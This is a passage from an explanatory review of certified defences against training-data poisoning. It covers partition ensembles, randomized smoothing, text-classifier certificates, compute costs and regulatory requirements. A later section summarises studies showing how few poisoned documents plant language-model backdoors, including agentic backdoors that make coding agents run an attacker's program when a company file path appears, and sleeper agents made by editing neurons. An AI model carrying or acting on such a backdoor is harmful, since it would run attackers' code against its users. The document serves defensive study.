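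Splitting can still save memory. The network in that experiment needs a table of similarities between every pair of training images, which for CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion entries. Splitting the images into ten parts of 5,000 reduces the total to 250 million.

A real network has finite width, so the certificate holds for it only approximately. It also covers only false labels.

### When the data change

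Published compute figures usually cover a single training run on a fixed dataset. Deployed systems receive new data and sometimes have to delete old data, for example when a contributor withdraws their photographs.

In DPA, adding or deleting one image changes only one part of the training set, so the defender can update an old certificate by retraining one model and keeping the other models' votes. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, this takes a minute and a half. Finite Aggregation requires d retrainings. RAB and DP-SGD require retraining all N models, because every model could have learned from the image. Bounds on a single training run must also be recomputed from scratch.

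DPA's advantage shrinks when images arrive in batches. If m new images fall into k parts at random, the expected number of parts that change is k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^m). For 100 new images, this is about 43 parts when k = 50 and 95 when k = 1,000. Using more parts therefore reduces the compute needed for updates but increases the compute needed for queries.

The label-flip version of DPA loses this advantage. Levine and Feizi sort the images and assign each one to a part by its position in the list. A new image shifts every later one into a different part, so nearly all the models usually have to be retrained. The shared network that learns visual features was also trained on every image. A defender who expects frequent updates could assign images by a hash instead.

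DPA also requires sorting the images within each part. Wang and Feizi sort by hash value instead of comparing images pixel by pixel, which reduces the worst-case work for n images of D values each from about D · n · log n to n · (D + log n). For their ImageNet data, this cuts the work to about a twentieth, though sorting takes little compute compared with training.

### When the inputs keep coming

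If each certificate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stating too large a radius, a service that certifies a million inputs could issue about 1,000 false certificates. Dividing the error rate among the inputs, as is done for a benchmark test set, solves this with a moderate increase in the number of models. With a unanimous vote, the number needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the error rate. Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ triples the number of models from 1,000 to 3,000.

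A service that runs indefinitely can give input number i an error rate of α/(i(i + 1)). These rates never add up to more than α, however many inputs arrive. The millionth input gets a rate of about 10⁻¹⁵, and certifying the same radius at that rate requires 5,000 models. The defender has to train them before knowing how many inputs will come.

This calculation assumes that nobody chooses inputs after seeing the models' votes. RAB uses the same N sampled models for every input, so a user with enough queries could search for inputs on which those models happen to give misleading votes. Replacing the sample would require training another N models. DPA avoids this problem because it does not sample its models.

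### A budget for a language model

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026) measures the compute used by a large partition ensemble. The experiment adapted a language model with about a billion parameters to choose software tools for a user's request. It split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on each. Training and deploying all 500 adapters took under two hours on one GPU.

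One adapter trained on all 50,000 examples would process as much data as the 500 adapters combined, so two hours is a reasonable upper estimate for it too. The last column is based on 1,000 such training runs on noisy data. Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, so the column represents a hypothetical defence that alters words at random without using extra compute.

| | One model | 500 partitions | 1,000 noisy trainings |
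|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 GPU-hours | 2 GPU-hours | 2,000 GPU-hours |
| One response, models run in turn | 0.3 s | 150 s | 300 s |
| 10,000 responses | 0.8 GPU-hours | 417 GPU-hours | 833 GPU-hours |
| Retraining after one new example | 2 GPU-hours | 14 GPU-seconds | 2,000 GPU-hours |

The noisy trainings would keep one GPU busy for 83 days. But after only 48 responses, the partition ensemble has used more compute for answering than for training. At 10,000 responses a day, answering with the noisy ensemble would take less than three days to match the 2,000 GPU-hours used to train it. From then on, running it would take about twice as much compute as running the partition ensemble. Training would again use more compute than answering only if the data changed every day or two.

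Running the models in parallel brings the response time back to 0.3 seconds, but it takes 500 GPUs and does not reduce the total work. The models also have to wait for each other, because they vote on every piece of text before any of them can continue. Voting on several pieces at once reduces the waiting, but the models then agree less often, which shrinks the certificates.

Sharing layers reduces the amount of computation. In a second version, the adapters changed only the last three of the model's 16 layers, so the first 13 ran only once per input. This made responses up to 5.9 times faster, reducing the time to about 25 seconds. Accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median radius from 249 examples to 163.

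Storage is less of a problem. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million numbers, and an adapter of the size used here has 32,768. Five hundred adapters therefore take up about four times as much space as the matrix.

To cover the pretraining data as well, the defender would have to repeat pretraining. If one run costs $10 million, a thousand noisy runs would cost $10 billion. Five hundred partitions would cost $10 million in total, but each model would learn from 0.2% of the text, and every response would need 500 full-sized models. The square-root rule would, in theory, remove the extra compute per response by making each model about 22 times narrower, shrinking layers from 4,096 neurons to 183. Models that narrow, trained on so little text, probably could not write well enough to be worth certifying.

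## Checking a reported certificate before relying on it

One published proof of robustness to poisoning undercounted the attacker's influence, and inherited training code would have invalidated another certificate without any visible sign. Readers can also misinterpret correct figures if they misunderstand what is being counted. A defender can catch many of these problems by reading the paper closely and then testing the code.

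### What the percentage counts

Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy over all test images, but Weber and colleagues' figures for RAB cover only the triggered inputs that fooled an undefended model. Suppose an attack fools an undefended model on 400 of 1,000 triggered signs, and a defence certifies correct answers for 100 of those 400 and for 480 of the other 600. The defence's certified accuracy is 25% by Weber and colleagues' count and 58% over all the signs.

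The narrower count shows whether the defence helps where an undefended model fails. But different attacks fool the model on different inputs, so the figures are hard to compare between papers, or even between attacks in the same paper. A fair comparison needs the raw counts for both groups of inputs.

Attack success rates can similarly depend on whether the test includes images that already belong to the attacker's target class, which the rate alone doesn't show. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* measures success by putting the trigger on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, including the 50 or so in the target class, so a perfect model without a backdoor would score 0.1%. With ten equally common classes, the same method would give such a model an attack success rate of 10%.

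### Budgets and refusals

Pointwise certified accuracy assumes the attacker can use the full budget on a different set of changes for each input, so it is a safe lower bound on accuracy over the whole test set. If 60% of the images are correctly classified and certified against ten changes, no single set of ten changes can push accuracy below 60%. The median radius is easier to misread. On the traffic signs it was 20, but half of the test images had smaller radii or were misclassified, and an attacker may target only one sign.

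Defences that can abstain from answering need another check. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a type of guarantee for test inputs that requires the model to give any two sufficiently similar inputs the same answer, unless it abstains on at least one of them. A model that always abstains meets this condition, as does one that an attacker can push from "stop" to no answer. That change is a successful attack if the model is in a car that ignores unrecognised signs.

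The reader should look for three counts over the same inputs: certified and correct, certified and wrong, and not certified. If a system certifies 45 correct and 5 wrong answers out of 100 and abstains on the rest, its certified accuracy is 45%, but a vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy on the inputs it answers. PECAN, for example, abstained on most of the triggered malware, so a figure that left out its abstentions would be misleading.

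### Repeating the training run

The proof for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) requires identical data to produce an identical base model every time, so the defender sorts the images and fixes the random seeds. Levine and Feizi use the number of each part of the training data as its seed, because different seeds make the base models' errors less alike and the vote more accurate.

Even with a fixed seed, training may not be repeatable, because some graphics-card operations add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. To test for this, the defender can shuffle the training file, train again, and compare the saved models byte by byte. Any difference means DPA's proof does not apply to the code.

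Levine and Feizi assigned images to parts by the sum of their pixel values, and later papers copied this method. With 16 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 70,003 goes to part 3, and brightening one pixel by one grey level moves it to part 4. Wang and Feizi report that this led some researchers to assume, wrongly, that attackers of such defences can easily aim poison at a base model of their choice. The pixel sum was only a convenient choice for experiments, and the certified radius already allows for the worst placement of poison.

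Wang and Feizi's replacement hash multiplies each pixel value by a random weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by p, a prime just above 2⁴⁸. The weights are whole numbers below p. If two images differ in a pixel, only one of the p possible weights for that pixel would give them the same hash, whatever the other weights are, so the chance of a collision is at most 1 in p. Wang and Feizi compute two such hashes with independent weights, which makes the chance that any two of the 1,281,167 training images share both about 10⁻¹⁷.

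Avoiding collisions also helps make training repeatable when the defender sorts images by hash, since the order of two images with the same hash could depend on which arrived first.

The theorem for the version of DPA that certifies only against false labels assumes that the training set contains no exact duplicate images. An attacker who can only change labels cannot create duplicates, but scraped data may already contain them, so the defender has to check for them before relying on the certificate.

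### Keeping the base models apart

Even a tiny leak between parts of the training data can invalidate a certificate. Levine and Feizi had to recalculate the normalisation constants for each part because a program written for ordinary training had calculated them over the whole dataset, which they call a minor error. Adding one white image to 50,000 changes the average brightness by at most 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in DPA that would have reduced every certified radius to zero.

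One inserted example can also influence several models if the defender removes near-duplicates across the whole dataset, chooses the number of training passes using all the data, or builds a shared vocabulary from all the text. These steps are safe if the defender does them separately within each part of the dataset, or bases them on trusted data from elsewhere.

One test can catch many of these mistakes. The defender inserts a single example into the raw data, reruns the whole program, and checks that exactly one saved model has changed. For DPA, this takes about as much compute as training the ensemble once. A few such tests cannot prove that each example affects only one model, because an ordinary example might not change a setting that the models share. The inserted examples should therefore include extreme ones, such as a blank image or one with an unusual label.

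### Adding up the poison

A certificate is unreliable if its proof is wrong, even if the code is correct. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used differential privacy to certify predictions against poisoning, and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identifies a mistake in one of their theorems.

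The theorem concerns training with DP-SGD, which limits how far each example can move the model in one step and then adds noise. If the limit is 1, r poisoned examples can shift the total update by up to r, but the original argument used a limit of 1 for all r examples together.

A reader can find this error without following the proof by trying an extreme case in which every batch contains the entire training set. In each step, a thousand poisoned examples can then push the model a thousand times as far as one can. Under the original assumption, both attacks have a limit of 1, so the certificate would treat them as equally strong.

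The corrected theorem divides the noise level by r, the number of poisoned examples. In the CIFAR-10 settings from the joint experiments, each example joins a batch with probability 0.00256 and the noise level is 3. With 50 poisoned examples, a batch has a 12% chance of containing at least one. The correction lowers the effective noise from 3 to 0.06 because it treats any batch with a poisoned example as if it contained all 50. This is valid but very cautious, since the chance that a batch contains two or more is only about 0.7%. The 2026 paper's method is less cautious because it weights each possible number of poisoned examples by its probability.

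Any figure that depends on the original theorem needs recalculating. Readers can spot other errors of this kind from the published numbers alone. A reported radius is wrong if it exceeds half the number of parts for DPA, or the sampling ceiling for RAB.

Rounding can also cause a program to break a guarantee even when the proof behind it is correct. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, where closer study of working software revealed floating-point attacks. They recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open-source privacy library whose developers check both the code and the proofs.

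### Attacks beyond the radius

A defence may still help when an attack exceeds the certified radius. Wang and Feizi tested this on ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels. They put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels to the target class. The large square was 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, and the small one was a single pixel. The table shows attack success rates for one model trained on all the data and for DPA with 16 parts.

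| Poisoned images | Average per part | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 parts | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

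With 16 parts, a DPA certificate can cover at most eight insertions or deletions, which is four altered images. Yet DPA greatly weakened the large-square attack with 32 poisoned images, eight times that number. Most of this protection was gone at 128 images, and almost all of it at 384. Against the single-pixel attack, DPA still worked with thousands of poisoned images.

Wang and Feizi attribute the pattern to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data leaves the percentage of poison in each part roughly unchanged but reduces the number of poisoned images. The vote helps because how well a base model learns the backdoor depends on that number, not only on the percentage. A network that sees two images with a black square can memorise them individually without learning that the square means the target class. Eight examples are often enough for it to learn that rule when the trigger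 is a large square, but 240 are usually too few when the trigger is one pixel.

The extra protection is hard to predict. To reach a success rate of about 85% with the large square, the attacker needed 64 images against one model and somewhat more than 128 against 16 parts, so splitting the data 16 ways only about doubled the poison required. More parts do not always help either. With 32 large squares, the attack succeeded 47.36% of the time against seven parts and 50.64% against nine. Wang and Feizi treat poisoning overfitting as an assumption about the attack and the training method, and suggest that attackers could design poison to avoid it. Beyond the certified radius, DPA is therefore an empirical defence and needs the same tests as any other.

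### Comparison with empirical defences

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues re-tested 15 empirical defences in about 3,000 experiments. They included neither RAB nor DPA, so any comparison with certified defences is indirect. Of these 15, only Metasift, which acts on the data before training, worked on ImageNet. The next table compares it with the 16-part ensemble. The two sets of experiments used different networks and attacks, and Wang and Feizi's smaller images made their task harder.

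| | DPA, 16 parts | Metasift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 18.29% | about 71% |
| Poisoned images in the tests | 32 to 3,843 | about 6,400 to 256,000 |
| Attack success | 22.51% to 99.61% with the large square, at most 2.13% with one pixel | at most 0.7% against three known attacks |
| Poison covered by a proof | up to eight insertions or deletions | none |

Models trained with Metasift classified only about 9% to 13% of ordinary images correctly on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, even though most defenders would choose Metasift based on the numbers above. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which may have put some defences at a disadvantage. A defender with no known attack to tune against may be in much the same position.

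Results also depended on the type of attack. On CIFAR-100, two other defences cut the success of simple visible triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the poisoned images' labels correct, got past most of the defences. The defence that best balanced protection and accuracy still let it succeed about 22% of the time, with accuracy at 53%. DPA's certificate applies in the same way to both kinds of attack.

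Chance also affects the results of empirical tests. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy stayed stable, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A single good result is therefore weak evidence. Fewer than half of the papers on these defences report accuracy on ordinary inputs, and only about 5% report running time, though a buyer would need to know both. Three of the re-tested defences failed to finish some runs within ten hours.

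Filtering the data before training a certified ensemble can break the certificate. Many filters score an example by comparing it with the rest of the dataset, so one inserted image could change which clean images the filter removes and therefore the contents of many parts. The proof still holds if the filter runs separately inside each part, where it has less data, or if it scores each example alone by a fixed rule.

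### Does a certificate provide security?

Cullen and three colleagues argue that certificates as researchers now present them may offer "more security theater than actual security". All four also worked on *Enhancing the Antidote*, so the criticism comes from inside the field. Their formal argument concerns changes to test inputs and excludes backdoors, but much of it applies to them too.

Cullen and colleagues' main point is that a certified radius measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If an attacker has already altered the input, the model can certify the attacker's answer. That certificate looks the same as one for a correct answer, and in deployment there is no true label to check it against. Poisoning raises the same problem, as in the earlier ensemble that certified the wrong sign. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate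 is currently a reliable signal.

They also warn that radii can help an attacker by showing where a successful attack cannot lie, which narrows the search. They would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For poisoning, the risk is probably greatest in systems that retrain regularly on outside contributions. A contributor who could see the current radii would know which inputs need the fewest poisoned examples and could target them in the next version.

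Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but argue that a word like "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other security measures. They add that people without technical training will also make decisions based on certificates, even if certificates are meant for specialists.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for input changes of limited mathematical size, and calls robustness to such changes a minimal requirement where security is critical. It also argues that proofs end the cycle of defences and new attacks, and that accuracy and certified robustness may not fundamentally conflict. The argument about ending the cycle applies well to poisoning, since Abad and colleagues show how unreliable testing can be. The argument about accuracy is harder to extend, because the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if true, sets a limit that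 better proofs cannot raise.

Cullen and colleagues agree with the mathematical claim that the prediction cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified limit. A supplier could avoid much of the confusion by stating that condition with the result. For DPA on the traffic signs, the supplier could write, "Half of our test images keep their correct label if an attacker inserted or deleted at most 20 training images."

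## Comparing certified budgets with the poisoning of language models

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. Most certificates for text cover much smaller models that sort film reviews, social media posts or news items into two to four classes. The budgets in these certificates count trigger words or edits to the test text, so a defender cannot directly compare them with a number of poisoned documents.

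### Certificates for text classifiers

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides words, rather than training examples, among the base models, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd divided pixels.

1. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups, so the same word always lands in the same group.
2. The defender turns each training text into m shorter texts, one for each group of words. Each keeps the original label, and its words go into a fixed order.
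3. The defender trains one base model on each group.
4. The defender splits a test text in the same way, and the base models vote.

A trigger made of t different words can affect at most t base models, whether the words appear in the training data, the test text or both, so the certificate covers training and test changes jointly. Its radius is half the winning class's lead in votes, as in DPA, but is measured in trigger words. The certificate holds however many training texts contain the trigger. Sorting the words also protects against triggers based on sentence structure, because no base model receives the original word order.

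The drawback is that each base model receives very little text. Pei and colleagues tested three, five and seven groups. Seven groups can cover at most three trigger words, and each of the seven models then receives fewer than three words of an average 19-word film review. They also describe ways to improve accuracy, such as giving every base model the whole test text, but the proof no longer holds with these changes.

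The proof covers an attacker who adds trigger words to existing texts and rearranges them. A newly written document can put words into every group, so the certificate does not cover even one inserted document. As in RAB, the reference dataset keeps the attacker's false labels.

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) protects the same kind of classifier with noise. It randomly replaces words in the training and test texts with synonyms, takes a majority vote, and derives a certificate from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as RAB does. It reports certified accuracies of 65.5% to 89.3% on three datasets, after four known kinds of attack poisoned 1% or 10% of the training texts. Without a defence, accuracy on ordinary texts was 86% to 98%.

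The proof does not seem to cover all four attacks. Two of them insert words or a whole sentence, but swapping synonyms never changes the length of a text. For those two attacks, a player in the guessing game behind the lemma could always tell the two noisy datasets apart by counting words, so the bound would allow no certificate.

Some of the figures also conflict. In three of the 12 settings, certified accuracy and attack success rate add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if both are measured on the same triggered texts from outside the attacker's target class. For film reviews with 10% poison and inserted words as the trigger, certified accuracy is 88.58% in one table and 82.89% in another.

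*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who downloads a pretrained model that may have a backdoor, then fine-tunes it on clean data. The defender adds noise to the model's upper layers during fine-tuning and makes 20 noisy copies of the fine-tuned model. For each test text, a search program tries small edits to find the passage that most affects the answer, since a trigger should have a large effect. The defender then makes random edits, mostly in that passage, and the 20 copies vote on the answer.

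Let n be the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the trigger, and ω the probability that the random edits change any one of them. If p is the lower bound on the correct answer's share of the vote, the certificate requires

p − (1 − ω^n) > 0.5

The term in brackets is the chance that some of the trigger survives. If all 20 copies agree, p is 0.86 at 95% confidence. Then ω must exceed 0.64 for a one-token trigger, 0.80 for two tokens and 0.95 for nine tokens, about half the length of an average film review.

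This proof relies on the search having found the trigger, because ω is high only in the passage the search picks out. It also assumes that the noisy model agrees with an unpoisoned model on text without a trigger. The defender has neither the trigger nor the unpoisoned model, so they cannot check these conditions directly.

The certified accuracies below come from He and colleagues, who tested both TextGuard and their own method, FRS. The budget is the share of the test text that the attacker may edit.

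| Share edited | Film reviews, TextGuard | Film reviews, FRS | Offensive posts, TextGuard | Offensive posts, FRS | News topics, TextGuard | News topics, FRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.34% | 78.92% | 75.84% | 81.20% | 70.22% | 74.71% |
| 30% | 57.83% | 67.20% | 62.18% | 70.97% | 56.93% | 64.16% |
| 50% | 41.27% | 53.75% | 46.92% | 57.86% | 41.86% | 51.25% |

The film review figures in the last row conflict with the rest of the paper. The largest certified radius that He and colleagues report for any review is 48.63% for FRS and 43.20% for TextGuard, so no review should have a certificate at 50%. The TextGuard figures also look too high because, with 20 base models, its formula covers at most ten trigger words, and 30% of an average news item is 11 words.

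TextGuard has the clearest proof of the three, and FRS is the only one meant for backdoors in pretrained models. None of them gives a budget as a number of poisoned documents.

### From a label to an answer

All three methods need a short, fixed list of possible answers, such as a classifier's labels, so that matching votes can be counted together. Language models can give equally good answers in different words, so a vote on whole answers may have no clear winner.

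The defender can hold a vote on each token in turn, as the February 2026 work on certifying text generation does. But each token depends on the ones before it, so the certified radius for a whole answer is only as large as the smallest radius among its tokens. If each token independently has a 95% chance of a large enough radius, a 20-token answer is certifiable 36% of the time and a 200-token answer less than 0.01% of the time.

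A guarantee that no word will change is also stricter than most users need. The same work therefore considers an easier guarantee, that the attacker cannot obtain one particular harmful output. Suppose that 500 base models choose an agent's next action, with 300 votes for searching the files, 195 for opening a browser and five for deleting the files. An attacker can make the browser win by switching 53 votes, so the ordinary certified radius is 52 poisoned examples. For deletion to win, it must overtake both other actions. Even a tie between deleting and searching takes at least 162 switches, which leave 167 votes for each and 166 for the browser. A certificate against deletion alone therefore covers 161 poisoned examples, about three times as many.

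The defender must know in advance which outputs are harmful. This is feasible for a list of tools, but harmful code or advice can take too many forms to list. A subtle security flaw in generated code, for example, might have no fixed text to rule out.

Certification is also harder for agents that work in many steps, because they read web pages, files and the results of their own commands, any of which may contain the trigger. A certificate for the user's request does not cover a page that the agent opens five steps later. The defender could certify every step separately, but the chance that all of them have a large enough radius falls as the task gets longer, as it does with more tokens.

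### What attackers have achieved

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how the amount of poison required depends on model size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by how much less predictable the trigger made the model's text.

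The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned documents therefore predicted success much better than their percentage of the training data.

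The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands.

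The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in an ordinary request from that company's staff. The team ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. With the file path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of requests. In a single run, the command appeared 50.9% of the time on average.

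The right figure depends on how often the agent meets the trigger. An attacker who needs one success among many users can use the share of requests that produce the command at least once in 32 runs, while the risk to a user making a single request is closer to the share of all runs that produce it. Repeated tries help the attacker less than they would if every request were equally vulnerable. With the rare string, the command appeared in 1.8% of runs. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, about 44% would have produced it at least once in 32 runs, but only 10.5% did, so a small number of requests must account for most of the successes.

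| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, all model sizes | 100 | under 0.0015% | failed |
| Gibberish, all model sizes | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | worked at every size |
| Malicious command, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of requests in 32 runs |
| Malicious command, rare string, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% of requests in 32 runs |
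| Malicious command, file path, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% of requests in 32 runs |

The result with 2,500 documents comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave an even lower rate of 0.8%. The exact figures mean little when the rates are this low, but the same requests without the trigger never produced the command.

The 250 documents in the gibberish attack contained about 420,000 tokens and the 2,500 shorter ones about 500,000, yet the outcomes were very different. The amount of poison an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the backdoor has to do and how much training it must survive, so 250 documents should not be treated as a universal threshold.

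Larger models were more vulnerable in the agent experiments. At 0.1% poison, the file-path attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes this difficulty.

The file-path trigger suits a data-only certificate because the path belongs in the request, and comparing the agent's answers with and without the path would make little sense. Such certificates assume that the trigger does not fool a clean model. That assumption held here, as the models that Hu and colleagues trained on clean data never produced the command.

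Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini's team that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. They add that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training corpus of three trillion tokens. The 0.27% figure looks too high, because it implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma, or 120 billion tokens, and English Wikipedia has only a few billion. But 6.5% of a few billion is still several hundred times the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish attack, so the conclusion that such attacks are practical still holds.

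Attackers can also plant backdoors without poisoning pretraining text. In *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security teams, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, though advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits. Poison budgets do not cover edited checkpoints.

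### How many models a certificate would take

A partition defence can cover at most half as many inserted documents as it has parts. To cover 250 documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree, each trained on 1/500 of the corpus. The largest models in the gibberish experiments were trained on 260 billion tokens, about 20 for each parameter. The table shows a corpus of that size divided into parts, with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

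| Documents to cover | Fewest parts | Tokens per part | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 | 520 million | 26 million |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 52 million | 2.6 million |
| 500,000 | 1 million | 260,000 | 13,000 |

A model with 26 million parameters is about a quarter of the size of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that many text classifiers still build on. In the last row, each model would learn from about two or three novels' worth of text. These numbers are the best case because they assume that all the models vote for the same token every time, which rarely happens. If the winning token led by half of the votes, the developer would need twice as many parts. If it led by a fifth, the developer would need five times as many.

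If a corpus of a billion documents is split into 1,000 parts, a certificate can cover at most 500 poisoned documents, or 0.00005% of the corpus. The 0.1% poisoning rate in the agent experiments is 2,000 times higher, though it is a share of tokens rather than documents.

But percentages make the defence look worse than it is against the gibberish attack. If an attacker needs about 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, a developer with more clean text can divide the corpus into more parts without making each part smaller. This fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Training 500 models of 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens each would require six trillion tokens, and some public web corpora are larger than that. Training 500 models of 13 billion parameters would require 130 trillion tokens.

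The larger problem is that voting cannot give such an ensemble a skill that all its models lack. A vote among 600-million-parameter models might be good enough to classify text, but a single large model would be a better choice for writing software.

A much smaller ensemble might still stop the attack in practice. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into three parts, each part gets about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. An attacker who knew the hash could put all 250 into one part but would then control only one of three votes. The attacker could also put 125 into each of two parts, but it is unclear from the published results whether 125 are enough. With three parts, the certificate covers only one poisoned document, so any protection beyond that would be empirical. It would fail against attackers who can post more documents.

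Adding noise is not an easy solution, because the noise would have to hide whole documents instead of a few altered words. Training with differential privacy can limit the influence of whole documents, but the published backdoor certificates based on it come from small image datasets.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison training data or pretrained components. The article does not set a poison budget or require a mathematical proof. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties, including adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity, but these do not require a certificate against poisoning either.

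The NIST taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It lists voting ensembles and randomised smoothing as possible mitigations, along with measures such as cleaning the training data, but does not specify how large a certified radius should be. A company could therefore follow both documents without certifying the robustness of its models.

This leaves a developer free to choose the evidence. For a small classifier trained on records from known suppliers, certified accuracy at a stated number of poisoned records would be useful in the technical file, but only with evidence that an attacker could not exceed that number. No practical method certifies the pretraining data of a frontier language model, so its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) could include a certificate only for some smaller component.

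Requiring providers to certify every system would probably do little good at present. They could comply with a certified radius of one example, or with a certificate that covers the fine-tuning data but not the pretrained model. It would be more useful to require them to state which data an attacker could reach, how much of it, and what evidence they have for each source.

### Fine-tuning data

Certified budgets and attack sizes are much closer for fine-tuning, where datasets are small and developers usually know who supplied them. Souly and colleagues cite an attack in which 100 poisoned examples gave a language model a negative view of chosen phrases. In the 500-part tool-selection experiment from February 2026, the median certified radius was 249 examples. That is larger than the attack, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

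Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning as in pretraining. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Adding clean examples to a single model's training data is therefore a poor defence, but a partition defence can use them to divide the data into more parts.

This certificate requires trusting the pretrained model. That may be reasonable for a company that trained the model itself under strict controls, but it is harder to justify for a model downloaded from an anonymous source. The agent experiments also show that a backdoor from pretraining can survive three stages of clean training.

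When a developer buys data from contractors, one dishonest contractor could easily supply more than 249 examples. The developer can put each contractor's data in a separate part instead of assigning examples to parts individually. With 40 contractors, a dishonest one can then change only one vote, however many examples they poison. A prediction with a lead of 20 votes out of 40 would be safe against nine dishonest contractors, or ten if it wins ties. The parts would differ in size and quality, which might make the base models less accurate, and the developer would have to stop one person from posing as several contractors.

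The same idea could apply to web text, with each website assigned to one part. An attacker who posted 250 documents on one site would then affect only one model. This assignment would help less with sites such as Wikipedia, where anyone can write, or against an attacker who registers hundreds of sites.

### Classifiers used as filters

Language-model developers use classifiers to remove unwanted text from training data and to screen users' requests. Existing robustness proofs apply to these classifiers because their answers are short, often only yes or no. Their training data is worth protecting because a poisoned filter could let through any text that contains a trigger.

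Larger base models seem to reduce the loss of accuracy. When He and colleagues compared defences on offensive posts under one attack, replacing BERT-base with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised accuracy on ordinary posts from 77.3% to 88.6% for TextGuard and from 85.6% to 92.2% for FRS. Running 20 copies of a model that size on every document in a web corpus would be very expensive, though using them to screen a company's incoming messages might not be.

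TextGuard also offers a collective certificate, which suits bulk filtering. The same trigger corrupts the same groups in every text, so the defender can try every possible combination of corrupted groups and report the worst accuracy over the whole test set. With seven groups and a three-word trigger, there are only 35 combinations to try.

A certified filter can still be bad at recognising poison, since a certificate does not make its answers correct. If an attacker posts 10,000 documents and the developer wants at most 100 to get through, the filter must catch 99% of them, including ones that look like ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle and suggest checking an agent's commands before they run as a more practical defence. A certified classifier could help with that check, as long as its training data came from a separate source.

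### Retrieval

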